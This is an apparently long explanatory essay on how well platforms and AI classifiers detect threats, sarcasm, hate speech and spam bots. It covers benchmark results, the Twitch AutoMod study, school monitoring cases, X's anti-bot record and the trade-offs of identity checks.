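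In 2022, SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing, included a sarcasm task called iSarcasmEval. Its organisers asked people to supply their own tweets and say which ones they had meant sarcastically. A stranger's label records only how the tweet looked to that stranger, so a model tested on such labels would be marked correct when it repeated the stranger's misunderstandings, such as taking Paul Chambers's airport joke for a threat.

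About one in seven of the English test tweets was sarcastic. Labelling them all sarcastic would have given an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.25. The best team scored about 0.61. Strangers who labelled an earlier set of tweets, collected in the same way, scored about 0.62 against the tweeters' own labels, so human readers may not do much better. The two scores come from different tweets and aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that many sarcastic tweets don't contain enough information for an outsider to recognise the sarcasm.

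Many researchers still use older data. *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (2025) tests its method on comments from a political forum and on tweets from a 2018 competition. Such old public posts may have been in the language models' training data, which would inflate their scores. Asking people to label their own posts would also work less well for threats than for sarcasm, because someone who had made a real threat would have good reason to call it a joke.

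The harmless posts in a test matter as much as the harmful ones. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) introduces a benchmark of real posts from Bluesky, a network that makes its posts and moderation labels public. The benchmark uses 1,000 posts from verified organisations to measure how often a system flags harmless content. This is an easy test, because organisations rarely post jokes that sound like threats. A more relevant set contains 1,000 posts that Bluesky's moderators left alone but that closely resemble ones they acted on. The researchers chose these posts to look for missed violations, but the set could easily include jokes that sound like threats.

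Some of the most relevant datasets leave out context for good reasons. *Harm or Humor* (2026), a benchmark of harmful jokes, omits names and profile links and doesn't identify the jokes' creators or link content across accounts. This protects people's privacy but removes much of the evidence about whether somebody was joking. *SarcasTraps* (2026) studies how sarcasm affects the detection of Turkish hate speech, though much hate speech contains no threat.

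### Results on satire and exaggeration

The most detailed recent results on satire are in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (2026), which tests models on sentences that switch between languages, taken from a Romanian satire dataset. The paper tests each model first with only instructions, then after further training on labelled examples. The table shows five of the models. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training.

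| Model | Ordinary sentences called satire, instructions only | Satire missed, instructions only | Ordinary sentences called satire, after training | Satire missed, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 49.6% | 20.1% | 30.2% |
| RoMistral 7B | 64.1% | 64.6% | 17.9% | 33.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.0% | 1.2% | 26.1% | 21.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 51.1% | 14.5% | 38.0% | 17.8% |
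| Gemma 4 31B | 40.6% | 19.1% | 22.2% | 21.7% |

With instructions alone, Gemma 3 labelled almost everything as satire, so it missed very little satire, but its balanced accuracy was 53%, barely better than guessing. Gemma 4 31B, its successor of similar size, was much better at recognising ordinary sentences and scored 70%. After training, the two models were almost level, at 76% and 78%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, with instructions alone, labelled 64.5% of ordinary sentences as satire and missed 11.7% of the satire.

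Asking the models to reason step by step didn't reliably help. Of the seven models that the researchers tested with and without this instruction, four became more likely to call an ordinary sentence satire when given it. None of these models was among the strongest available in October 2026, so the results probably understate what the best models can do. They are a better guide to the performance of models small enough for a platform to run on every post.

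If a platform used such a model to spare satire from removal, the most dangerous error would be to mistake a sincere threat for satire and let it through. Suppose a threat classifier has flagged 1,000 posts, of which 990 are satirical and 10 are sincere threats. If its error rates stayed the same, the trained Gemma 4 31B would clear about 775 of the satirical posts and 2 of the threats. Without the extra training, the model would clear 4 of the threats. With the trained model, reviewers would have about 223 posts left to check, which is less than a quarter of the original number, and the share that are threats would rise from 1% to about 3.5%. But error rates on Romanian satire may not carry over to threats at all.

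Everyday jokes about violence are more often exaggeration than satire. Someone who gets the message "I'm going to kill you" from a friend understands that the friend is annoyed. *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (2025) compares how people and language models interpret exaggerated prices. Each saw an item's true price and a speaker's statement about it, then estimated how likely the speaker was to find the item strikingly expensive. People gave higher estimates when the speaker exaggerated. GPT-4o-mini gave mostly similar estimates for exaggerated and literal statements. Gemini 1.5 Pro distinguished them better, but its estimates were too high overall. Claude, unlike people, gave lower estimates when the speaker exaggerated. This is weak evidence about current threat detection, because much stronger models have since replaced all three and exaggeration about a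 price is more likely to be harmless than exaggeration about murder.

Recognising that a post isn't literal and judging how serious it is are separate skills. *FigSIM* (2026) tests both on memes about suicide. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best at identifying metaphors, puns and irony, while Gemini 3 Pro was best at judging how severe the suicidal content was. Someone in danger can post an ironic meme, so a platform that dismissed everything ironic could miss people who need help.

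### A test of a live filter

Most benchmarks test models in a laboratory, but *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) tested AutoMod, the automatic chat filter that the live-streaming site Twitch offers. The study covers hate speech rather than threats, but it is valuable because outsiders rarely get to test a filter that a platform uses.

The researchers created Twitch channels that nobody else could watch and set up three automated accounts. One posted messages in the chat, another recorded those that appeared, and the third received Twitch's notices about messages that its filter, AutoMod, had held back. They took more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets and switched on all the filters for discrimination and slurs, at the strictest setting. Twitch repeatedly banned the test accounts, apparently because its defences against fraudulent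 activity recognised them as bots, so the team had to create 30 developer accounts.

| Dataset | Contents | Hateful messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | Real comments | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | Sentences written to fool classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | Machine-written hate, mostly without slurs | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Real hate expressed indirectly | 6% | 3% |
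| All four | | 22% | 16% |

AutoMod let through 78% of the hateful messages, and 94% on the dataset where it performed worst. On DynaHate, it blocked hateful and harmless messages equally often, which is no better than chance. DynaHate is deliberately difficult, but AutoMod also missed 81% of the SBIC comments that every labeller had considered offensive.

AutoMod relied heavily on particular words. About 90% of the hateful messages it missed contained no profanity. The researchers replaced the names of groups with slurs in 110 missed comments, and AutoMod then blocked all of them.

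Twitch's AutoMod also wrongly blocked harmless uses of sensitive words. Twitch's guidelines allow some otherwise forbidden words if a person clearly uses them in an empowering or affectionate way. Shukla and colleagues chose 20 sensitive phrases that weren't slurs and had GPT-4o write educational or empowering statements with them. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the statements at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest one. These rates are far above the 16% of harmless messages it blocked overall, because every statement contained a phrase likely to trigger it. A history teacher or a support group would use such phrases far more often than other people.

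The team also tested whether AutoMod's decisions depend on the rest of a conversation. It blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages when they appeared alone, and the same 35 when the researchers mixed in 100 harmless ones. They concluded that the filter does not use the conversation. That may be right, but the experiment is weak evidence for it, because even a person who read the whole chat would have no reason to excuse an insult surrounded by unrelated remarks. A better test would put the same message into a friendly conversation and a hostile one.

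The tests, run between December 2024 and January 2025, used only English, and Twitch may have changed the filter since. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found similar confusion between rude and harmful language in widely used classifiers tested in several languages. Even among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores, an average of 38% were offensive but didn't attack a protected group. The classifiers weren't accurate enough to remove posts automatically, but they ranked hateful tweets near the top, so they could help reviewers decide what to read first.

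### Jokes within a group

Members of a group often joke with words that would be insults from an outsider. *Qualitative analysis*, part of a 2026 postgraduate project, compares how people, Claude and Grok labelled such posts from Twitter and Gab. In one of the posts that caused the most disagreement, somebody swears about the trouble of taking out their braids, uses a word that can be derogatory and adds a laughing emoji. The project's two students labelled the post normal because they thought the author was probably Black and joking about herself, but both models labelled it offensive.

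Grok also misclassified mentions of a group as support for it. For example, it labelled a post accusing somebody of working with neo-Nazis as pro-Nazi hate speech. The students and two of the three people who originally labelled the post considered it normal.

The students attribute such disagreements to the models' reliance on trigger words and difficulty with humour. The examples fit that explanation, but the students guessed the posters' identities from the wording. They also chose the most disputed posts, so their examples can't show how often models misjudge this kind of humour. People made mistakes too. The students labelled a post containing two ethnic slurs as normal, and admit that they may have overlooked the slurs. They also recognised hate speech about the 2017 far-right rally in Charlottesville that all three original labellers had missed. Shared background can help labellers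 recognise threats as well as jokes, but platforms don't always employ labellers who have it.

### Jokes that platforms misjudged

In 2020 the Babylon Bee, an American satirical site, mocked a senator's questioning of the Supreme Court nominee Amy Coney Barrett. In its article, the senator demanded that Barrett be weighed against a duck, as in the Monty Python scene in which villagers want to burn a woman as a witch. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* on satire, Facebook removed the article for "inciting violence". The Babylon Bee appealed, but Facebook said a manual review had confirmed the decision. After news coverage of the case, Facebook restored the article and apologised, saying that satire can be hard for its systems to identify.

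The site's chief executive objected that this blamed software for a decision that a person had upheld. He had a point, since a reviewer who knew the scene should have recognised the joke. But checking the same text again was a weak safeguard if the reviewer didn't know the scene, or had only a few seconds and a rule about violent language. A small satirical account whose complaint hadn't gone viral might never have got its article back.

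In March 2018, a few weeks after updating its policy on glorifying self-harm, Twitter temporarily suspended many people for sarcastic remarks such as "kill me", according to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* on sarcasm. Some of the tweets were years old. The case study suggests that Twitter simply searched for a list of phrases, although the company doesn't seem to have confirmed this. Twitter asked users to delete the tweets and told at least some of them that people cared about them.

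The suspensions locked joking users out of their accounts and might have cut serious users off from friends who could help. Sending everyone the message of support without suspending them would have done much less harm to the jokers. Even when a platform can't tell which users are serious, it can choose a response that does little harm to those it misjudges.

### The Snapchat message

A more serious case dates from January 2025. *Snapchat shooting “joke” renews privacy concerns* (Ancell, 2026) notes that it went viral in August 2026. According to WJBC's *District 50 student teacher arrested for disorderly conduct for social media comment*, a 22-year-old student teacher in Washington, Illinois, was chatting online with friends while observing a class when a pupil closed her laptop. After logging back in, she told her friends what had happened and asked whether she should "shoot" the pupil.

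Antipov (2026), in *1 шутка в Snapchat, 1 ночь в тюрьме*, reports that Snapchat flagged the message and passed it to the FBI, which contacted the local police. Deputies came to the school and interviewed the student teacher. WAND's *Illinois student-teacher allegedly commented about shooting student* reports that they concluded she had written the message out of "exasperation" and posed no threat. They still arrested her for disorderly conduct. She spent the night in jail and lost her placement at the school.

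Accounts differ on how much of this happened automatically. Edison (2026), in *Student Teacher Sent a Private Snapchat Complaining About Her Workday*, writes that the message went to three people, that software alone flagged it, and that no formal charges followed. But according to Antipov, Snapchat says it combines automated tools with human review. It is unclear whether an employee read the message before the company contacted the FBI.

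It was reasonable to take the message seriously, since it came from somebody in a primary school and mentioned shooting a child. If she had meant it, waiting a day for more evidence could have been disastrous. But her earlier messages explained what had happened, and she had sent them all only to friends. A reviewer who read the whole conversation would have had good reason to doubt that the message was a plan. The arrest is harder to defend than the alert, because by then the deputies had concluded that she meant no harm.

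Antipov notes that Snapchat's latest transparency report lists nearly 200,000 cases involving threats and violence. We can't tell whether the student teacher's case was unusual without knowing how many of these cases led to police referrals and how many of those referrals concerned jokes.

### Monitoring in schools

Thousands of American school districts use software such as Gaggle or Lightspeed Alert to run similar checks on what pupils write on school accounts and devices, according to *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, an Associated Press investigation (Lurye, 2025). The programs look for signs that pupils might hurt themselves or others, and can notify school officials and the police.

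In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting with friends through her school account. They teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, which she wasn't. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied that they would kill all the Mexicans. The monitoring software Gaggle flagged the message, and the police arrested her that morning. Her parents say in a lawsuit that she was strip-searched and couldn't talk to them until the next day. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest and a psychological evaluation.

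Her mother called the comment "wrong" but said the context showed it wasn't a threat. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, replied that the school had misused the software, which is supposed to let adults intervene before a problem reaches the police. He wished the school had treated it as a "teachable moment". But a Tennessee law passed that year required schools to report any threat of mass violence immediately, which left staff little room to follow his advice. Whether a false alarm leads to a conversation or a night in a cell can therefore depend on state law.

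The best figures on false alarms come from Lawrence, Kansas, where the Associated Press obtained the school district's records. The Gaggle software sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. Officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 about homework. One former student says the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". It also wrongly identified pictures in a photography class as nudity.

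If the officials judged correctly, slightly more than a third of the alerts deserved some attention. That is far better than the 0.1% precision of the imaginary classifier that searched a day's 10 million posts for 100 real threats. But the comparison is too favourable to the software, because its alerts also cover self-harm and nudity, which are more common than plans for violence, and an alert can deserve attention without revealing any danger. The records don't show how many dangerous messages the software missed.

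The number of alerts also depends on how schools set up the system and what they count. Polk County, Florida, has more than 100,000 pupils, but its school safety programme received about 500 Gaggle alerts in four years, or roughly ten a month. Lawrence received about 120 a month. The Polk County alerts led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations for mental health evaluations. Some of these may have prevented a suicide, but a lawyer quoted by Lurye warned that many children remember the experience as traumatic. The children were hospitalised to find out whether they were at risk, so the hospitalisations don't prove that the alerts were right.

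Educators say the software has saved lives, and officials in Lawrence credit it with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Lightspeed's chief of staff, Amy Bennett, said the software helps understaffed schools identify early warning signs. Gaggle has claimed it saved 5,790 pupils' lives between 2018 and 2023, but the digital-rights group EFF objects that the company itself designed the measure behind that figure. The Knight Institute, which campaigns for free speech, cites an Associated Press finding that no independent research has confirmed that such products work.

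School monitoring software may save lives, but for now its false alarms are much easier to document than its benefits. Schools can't count saved lives by checking individual alerts, because a pupil who might have died but got help in time looks much the same afterwards as one who was never in danger. Researchers could compare similar districts that adopted the software at different times, but they would need many districts because suicides and attacks are rare.

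### Which mistakes could a better model prevent?

Language models clearly do better than filters that depend on particular words. Shukla and colleagues gave Twitch's guidelines to seven openly available models, with no special training, and asked them to classify messages. The models caught between 72% and 86% of the hateful messages, compared with 24% for AutoMod on the same test. Their F1 scores imply that between a fifth and a third of their flags were wrong. None of the models was newer than early 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

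The same kind of improvement could prevent other mistakes in this section. A language model trained on text about Monty Python should recognise the duck, and one given the whole essay should identify "mental health" as its subject. In these cases, the text contained the necessary information or referred to something widely known.

In Tennessee and Illinois, earlier messages explained the one that caused the alarm. A better model would help only if the system gave it the whole conversation, which is technically simple. The main objection is privacy, because the software would have to process more of what people write to their friends. That objection is weaker when a company already scans every private message and sends some of them to the police. Before reporting someone, the company should at least have a person read the surrounding conversation.

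Other information isn't on the platform. The deputies in Illinois could ask the student teacher what she meant and watch her answer. In the project on in-group humour, neither the students nor the models knew who had written the post about braids. A stronger model can't recover facts missing from its input, as with the identical sentences discussed earlier.

Authorities sometimes punish the author of a joke even when they recognise it as one. ProPublica reports that a 16-year-old was expelled and charged with threatening mass violence over a video, although his school acknowledged that he had meant it as a private joke. In another case, Nashville police arrested a 12-year-old who had shared a screenshot of threatening messages and told school officials that he was trying to warn others. Even a classifier that correctly labelled the video a joke and the screenshot a warning might not have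 changed either outcome, because the adults involved had already heard both explanations.

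## Could a capable engineer solve the problem?

Better software would have recognised the Babylon Bee's joke about the duck, and could have read the student teacher's earlier messages before anyone called the police. Such cases can make detecting bots and threats look like an ordinary engineering problem, which a platform could solve if it gave good engineers enough time and authority. Elon Musk made roughly this claim about spam bots when he set out to buy Twitter. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook's parent company, made a more cautious claim about hateful language.

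### The case for engineering

The claim that a capable engineer could solve the problem is most convincing if solving it doesn't require catching every bot and threat. Spammers still send vast amounts of email, but filters hide most of it and people still use email. By that standard, a social network would have solved its problem if users rarely saw bots or threats, genuine users rarely lost their accounts, and this stayed true for years.

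Platforms have private data that no outsider can match, and Facebook once used it to cut abusive accounts by an estimated 27% beyond what its other defences achieved. Language models can now read the whole thread around a flagged post in seconds, which no platform could afford to have people do for every post. Teams also respond faster, and X says it now blocks a new kind of spam within 12 to 18 hours rather than months later.

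Existing systems already stop a lot of bulk abuse. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data* that the company took down over 14 million fake accounts and blocked almost 65 million attempts to create spam accounts. If the two counts don't overlap, TikTok stopped about four-fifths of these accounts before they could post anything. These are the company's own figures, and they leave out the accounts it missed.

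### What Musk and Zuckerberg said

On 21 April 2022 Musk tweeted that if his bid for Twitter succeeded, "we will defeat the spam bots or die trying!" (Fortune, 2022). Four days later, in the statement announcing the deal, he also promised "authenticating all humans", according to another Fortune article.

Zuckerberg made his forecast four years earlier, on 10 April 2018. According to the official record of the U.S. Congress, he told senators he was "optimistic that over a 5- to 10-year period" Facebook would have AI tools that could get into "some of the nuances" of language and flag hate speech more accurately. Quartz reported that he could see AI taking a primary role in detecting hate speech, which goes further than what he said.

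His ten years end in April 2028, and the forecast as he worded it has largely come true. Language models that anyone can download catch far more hate speech than Twitch's older filter did. But he predicted only that software would get better at flagging hate speech. He did not predict that it would judge posts reliably or detect threats. He was also much less hopeful about deliberate opponents. At the same hearing he called the contest with Russian operators an "arms race", and he wrote in his statement that security "isn't a problem you ever fully solve".

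### X's record under Musk

X is the best available test of the stronger claim, because Musk has controlled the company's staff, code and data since 27 October 2022 and had publicly committed to removing the bots. All the account totals below come from X, whose announcements included neither false positive rates nor the share of bots it had missed.

| Date | What happened | What else X left out |
|---|---|---|
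| November 2022 | Twitter starts selling verification ticks for $8 a month, stops within days because of impersonators, and resumes in December | Any effect on the number of bots |
| October 2023 | New users in New Zealand and the Philippines have to pay $1 a year to post | How much spam the fee prevented |
| October 2025 | X removes 1.7 million reply-spam bots in a week | How many came back |
| April 2026 | X suspends 208 bots a minute | How many new ones appeared each minute |
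| July 2026 | X removes 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to reply | How it identified them |
| August 2026 | X finds a network of about 200,000 accounts | Who ran it, and how many people saw its posts |
| October 2026 | X suspends 13,000 accounts before the US midterm elections | How many were linked to each country |

Paid verification was meant to make bots expensive. Twitter had previously given blue ticks to public figures and organisations whose identity it had checked. The day after it began selling them, an account with a tick posed as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was now free. Paying for a tick doesn't prove that an account holder is who they say they are. X also ranks paying users' replies higher, so for $8 a month a spammer could buy a more prominent place in a thread.

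The purges were large, but their totals are hard to interpret. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced the removal of the 1.7 million bots in a post quoted in Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's X cracks down on 1.7 million spam bots* (2025). According to Social Media Today, he said six months later that X was suspending 208 bots a minute. At that rate X would remove about 2.1 million in a week, 23% more than in October. The totals can't show whether X had become better at finding bots or operators were creating more of them.

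Roboin's *X may continue its ban wave* (2026), a web developer's blog post, suggests that X was mainly suspending accounts that spammed Japanese users. Bier had said in March that Japan had more reply spam than any other country, and that foreign groups were targeting it to make money.

Social Media Today reports that Musk at one point claimed to have got rid of all the bots. The later purges show that this claim was either wrong or soon out of date. Social Media Today also notes that X's user count rose after he took over instead of falling by the 20% he had said were bots, but this is weak evidence against his claim because new users could have replaced the bots.

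#### One spammer, forty methods

Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* describes how Bier spent 24 hours in July 2026 posting about X's fight against chatbot spam. Most of the 42,000 accounts had been posting what he called "thought-leadership slop" about AI to get AI companies to pay them for promotion. One user said that X had wrongly marked his account as spam and that he got it back about 12 hours after asking for a review, but a single complaint can't show how often accounts were wrongly marked.

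Bier also described a spammer, known for the phrase "This guy is a great trader", who changed methods 40 times in six months, each time after X blocked the previous one. He joked that X might as well hire such people, because they knew its code as well as his team did.

The reported response time suggests that X limited the spam, even though it did not stop the spammer. If X blocked each of the 40 methods within 12 to 18 hours, the spammer could post on only 20 to 30 of about 180 days. If each method had lasted for months, as Bier says it would have at the old Twitter, two or three methods would have kept the spam going for the whole period.

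X may therefore have prevented most of this person's spam without stopping the person. But the estimate depends on Bier's figure, which may apply only to recent cases and may count from when X noticed a new method rather than when the spammer first used it.

#### Claims that outsiders can't check

Bier wrote in July that "99.99% of spam on X is economically-motivated". A month later X announced the network of 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. If every account in it was political, his percentage would require about 2 billion spam accounts on X. If only the 200 that posted about data centres were political, it would require 2 million. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* points out that X didn't disclose what the other accounts were doing, so outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to the truth. Bier may also have used 99.99% loosely to mean "nearly all".

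The size of a network is also a poor measure of its influence. DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, warns that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact", and recalls large foreign networks that had almost no audience. On 26 October 2022, the day before Musk bought the company, Twitter gave outside researchers the posts of six networks it had linked to China and Iran. Such data let researchers check a platform's description of a network, which they sometimes confirmed and sometimes didn't. In October 2026, by contrast, X attributed the 13,000 suspended accounts to operations involving Iran, China and Russia without giving a number for each, according to Sunil (2026), in *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*.

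Researchers can still test X without its help by buying fake engagement. NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026) assesses platforms partly on how well they block and remove fake accounts and on how much the fake engagement costs. Price is a useful measure because better defences should raise it, whatever a company says about its purges.

#### Was it a fair test?

X's record is an imperfect test of what engineers can achieve. By his own account, Musk had cut the staff from just under 8,000 to about 1,500 by April 2023. ChatGPT came out about a month after he took over, and tools like it made convincing replies easy to produce. In 2023 X also began paying some users a share of its advertising revenue, which gave spammers another reason to seek attention. A company that had kept its staff and not paid users for engagement might have done better.

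But the record counts against a simpler version of the claim, that bots survived at Twitter only because its managers didn't care enough. Musk repeatedly said he cared, and four years later spam was still enough of a problem that his head of product had put most of his team on it.

### "No technology in the world"

Bier has said that part of the problem has no technical solution. On 5 April 2026 he wrote that "no technology in the world" could fix the spam replies that a cryptocurrency account receives, because "80% of crypto is simply bots". Weeks earlier he had predicted that the financial incentive to spam would fall enormously within 30 days and soon be negative. *80% of Crypto Is Bots* (Okoth, 2026) reports both statements.

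His reason doesn't support his conclusion, because a detector's flags are more reliable when most accounts are bots. By his estimate, 8,000 of every 10,000 crypto accounts would be bots. A classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would catch 7,600 of them and wrongly flag 20 of the 2,000 humans, so more than 99% of its flags would be right. Detection is presumably hard because crypto scams make enough money for operators to keep changing their methods, which raises the classifier's error rates.

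Bier gave no evidence for the 80% either. He recommended limiting who may reply, a feature that X was testing with subscribers to its most expensive plan, so he had some commercial reason to play down the alternatives. But he could see more of X's data than any outside critic, and admitting that detection had failed can't have been good publicity. DigitalToday observes that if X moves from detecting spam to restricting access, it will have to find a new balance between openness and spam control.

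### Making spam unprofitable

A commercial spammer stops when the accounts no longer pay for themselves. For each account:

profit = daily earnings × days before removal − cost of setting it up

Better detection gets an account shut down sooner, a fee or an identity check makes it more expensive to create, and limits on replies reduce what it can earn. Suppose each of our diet-pill seller's accounts earns 50 cents a day and costs 20 cents to create.

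| Illustrative profit per account | Account lasts 10 days | Account lasts 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No fee | $4.80 | $0.05 |
| $1 fee | $3.80 | −$0.95 |

The fee barely reduces the seller's profit if accounts last for ten days. Fast removal eliminates nearly all the profit by itself, and adding the fee makes the seller lose money on every account. A small fee is therefore much more effective when detection is already fast, and a fee alone is a poor substitute for detection.

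#### Fees

A fee mainly stops people who need large numbers of cheap accounts. It does nothing to stop the use of hacked accounts, whose owners have already paid, and little to deter governments. At a dollar each, the 13,000 accounts that X suspended in October would have cost $13,000, which is trivial for a state.

A fee also excludes people who have no way to pay online, including many teenagers, and puts off those who only wanted to post once. That may be why Musk has suggested charging all users but has hesitated to do it. Even a one-dollar card payment reduces anonymity because it connects the account to a name in somebody's records, which matters to people such as a nurse who criticises her hospital under a pseudonym.

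#### Identity documents

An identity check can stop account thieves as well as bulk spammers. By April 2026, X was preparing to lock any account that posted about cryptocurrency for the first time, until its owner verified their identity. Someone who steals a gardener's ten-year-old account to promote a new coin probably can't produce the gardener's passport. But X would also lock out a gardener who had just become interested in cryptocurrency.

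People without an accepted document can't pass an identity check, and others have good reason not to try. The Iranian who posted the cartoon of Khamenei could not safely have attached a passport to the account. The documents are also valuable to criminals. X uses an outside company, Au10tix, for some of its identity checks. In 2024 it emerged that Au10tix had left administrator login details exposed online for more than a year, which could have given attackers access to people's documents.

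#### Liveness checks

In October 2026 X began asking some users to prove that they were human rather than to prove their name. MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026) quotes the company's notice that it may require a "quick liveness check" after "unusual or automated-looking activity". Hutchinson (2026), in *X adds liveness check to counter bots*, says users can submit a selfie video or use Apple's face or fingerprint recognition (Face ID or Touch ID). X also plans to accept a hand wave.

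This stops software that nobody is watching. It wouldn't stop the diet-pill seller, who could pass a ten-second check for each of 500 accounts in under an hour and a half. Face ID protects privacy better than a selfie video because an app receives only the result, not the face. But that also means X can't tell whether one person has passed the check for hundreds of accounts. X could tell from selfie videos, but only if it kept and searched a collection of its users' faces.

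Face checks also fail some people more than others. *Facial Differences and Biometric Identity Check Barriers* (Che, 2026) discusses acid attack survivors, people with conditions that affect the shape of the face or skull, and people healing from surgery. In a survey of adults with facial differences, 58% of those who had tried automatic passport gates said the gates worked only sometimes, occasionally or never.

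One commercial face check wrongly rejected only 0.14% of people in laboratory tests, but its certificate gives no separate result for people with facial differences. If one user in 1,000 had a facial difference and the check rejected all of them, the overall rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points. In 2025, India's Supreme Court ordered alternatives to checks that require people to blink. X's planned hand check could help some people whom face checks reject, if it is always available.

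#### Proof of personhood

None of these checks stops one person from opening many accounts. Proof of personhood is designed to prevent this. An organisation checks that it hasn't already enrolled a person, then gives them a digital credential. World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman, checks for duplicates by scanning people's irises and comparing each scan's code with those already enrolled.

When the person joins a platform, software can turn the credential into a code that is always the same on that platform but different everywhere else. The platform can then refuse a second account without learning the person's name, and two platforms can't match their users by comparing codes.

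If the system worked, the seller would have one account instead of 500. But the seller could still rent credentials from people who need the money, and a paid propagandist with one account would pass. People who live far from an enrolment centre or refuse an eye scan couldn't join. People with a legitimate reason for a second account, such as a teacher who separates work from private life, couldn't keep one.

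The credential can protect anonymity between platforms, but whoever enrols people has to handle sensitive biometric data. Kenya's government suspended World's enrolments in 2023 over privacy concerns. Wrongful bans would also be much more serious. Today a genuine user whose appeal fails can usually open another account, even where the rules forbid it. With one credential for life, they might never be able to return, so a platform should need stronger evidence before it bans anyone.

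#### Limits on who may reply

The feature that Bier recommended requires no documents or scans. Okoth describes it as allowing replies from an account's followers and from followers of those followers, while blocking everyone else. If it works exactly that way, a bot could get around the block by following its target, because anyone on X can follow anyone.

The limit would be much stronger if it instead admitted the people the author follows and the people they follow, because a bot would then need somebody else to choose to follow it. SybilRank, which ranks accounts by their friendships, relies on the same difference between what an operator can do alone and what needs another person's consent.

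Reply limits exclude newcomers and strangers, some of whom have something useful to say. A fraudster promoting a worthless coin could use the setting to keep out people who would warn buyers. But the setting barely affects privacy, and someone wrongly excluded can't reply to one person but keeps their account. For a problem like crypto spam, reply limits are therefore the least harmful of these measures, though they reduce only the spam in replies.

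### What engineers can keep improving

Bulk operators have to act on a large scale, which makes them easier to detect. If each account in a network has an independent 1% chance of making a mistake that exposes the rest, a network of 10 accounts has about a 10% chance of exposure, and a network of 500 has a chance of over 99%. The operator of the fox8 botnet made such a mistake by letting some accounts post ChatGPT's refusals. Engineers can raise the chance of exposure by comparing more kinds of evidence, such as payments, devices and timing, and keeping all of these separate costs the operator money.

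A team can also keep reducing its response time without recognising every new method in advance. If X had cut its response to each of the 40 methods from 18 hours to 6, the spammer's time on the site would have dropped from 30 days to 10. An engineer could set a target for response time, measure it every week and find out which step takes longest. But a team that rushed might suspend more genuine users, so it would also have to track the false positive rate.

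### What engineering can't settle alone

The same arithmetic also helps spammers. If a detector blocks 99% of new methods, a spammer who tries 100 independent variations has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and can then use that one for every account. Accuracy measured on last month's spam is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on next month's. Because spammers keep looking for weaknesses, engineers have to keep updating the detector.

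The main obstacle to detecting threats is missing context, because a joke and a real threat can use the same words, and no classifier can tell them apart from the text alone. An engineer can build a system that reads years of a person's private messages before deciding whether a post is a joke, but whether a company should do so is not an engineering question.

People also disagree about the labels that a detector is supposed to reproduce. In July 2025, while X was removing some bots, it began to let others write Community Notes, the short corrections that appear under misleading posts. Indicator reports that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

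X prohibits AI accounts from answering posts without human involvement but welcomes those that write notes about posts. The distinction may be sensible, since users rate the notes before X displays them, but no engineer could have discovered it by studying bots, because it depended on what X wanted to allow. A post saying "Death to Khamenei" raised a similar question about threats, and Meta and the Oversight Board answered it differently.

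A better classifier would delete fewer jokes for each threat it catches, but someone would still have to decide how many jokes are worth deleting to catch one more threat.

### Is good moderation impossible at scale?

In *Masnick's Impossibility Theorem* (2019), Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, argues that because of these difficulties, "content moderation at scale is impossible to do well". He means that it will always frustrate large numbers of people and will never match anyone's idea of the right level of moderation. He named the theorem after Kenneth Arrow's result about voting.

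He gives three reasons. People whose posts a platform removes usually think the posts were acceptable, so they will object. Moderation depends on judgement and context, which general rules can't capture. And on a large platform, even a tiny error rate produces an enormous number of errors. If Facebook judged 350 million photos a day with 99.9% accuracy, it would still make 350,000 daily mistakes. Journalists could easily find some of these and ask why Facebook hadn't caught them.

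To support the point about judgement, Masnick describes a conference at which content moderation specialists spent an hour judging eight cases and were not unanimous on any of them. This shows that experts disagree, but not how much, because unanimity is a very demanding test. If 100 people attended and each independently had a 97% chance of giving the usual answer, all of them would agree on a given case only about 5% of the time, and there would be a two-in-three chance that they were not unanimous on any of the eight.

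Arrow proved his theorem from stated conditions, whereas Masnick says he hasn't formalised his. The argument from scale is also weaker than it looks, because a large number of mistakes doesn't show that moderation is bad. At the same error rate, a platform with a thousand times as many users will make a thousand times as many mistakes, but each user is no worse off. Scale does make decisions worse by reducing the time available for each one. The Oversight Board could consult Farsi speakers about a single slogan, but no platform can do that for millions of posts a day.

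Masnick accepts that platforms can do better and doesn't conclude that they should give up. He objects to holding them to a standard that nobody could meet. An engineer can accept his theorem and still point out that raising accuracy from 99.9% to 99.99% would reduce the 350,000 daily mistakes to 35,000. Journalists would still have plenty of mistakes to report, but 315,000 fewer photos a day would get the wrong decision. A commenter on the article made a similar point by asking whether health inspectors should stop inspecting restaurants because they don't catch every problem.

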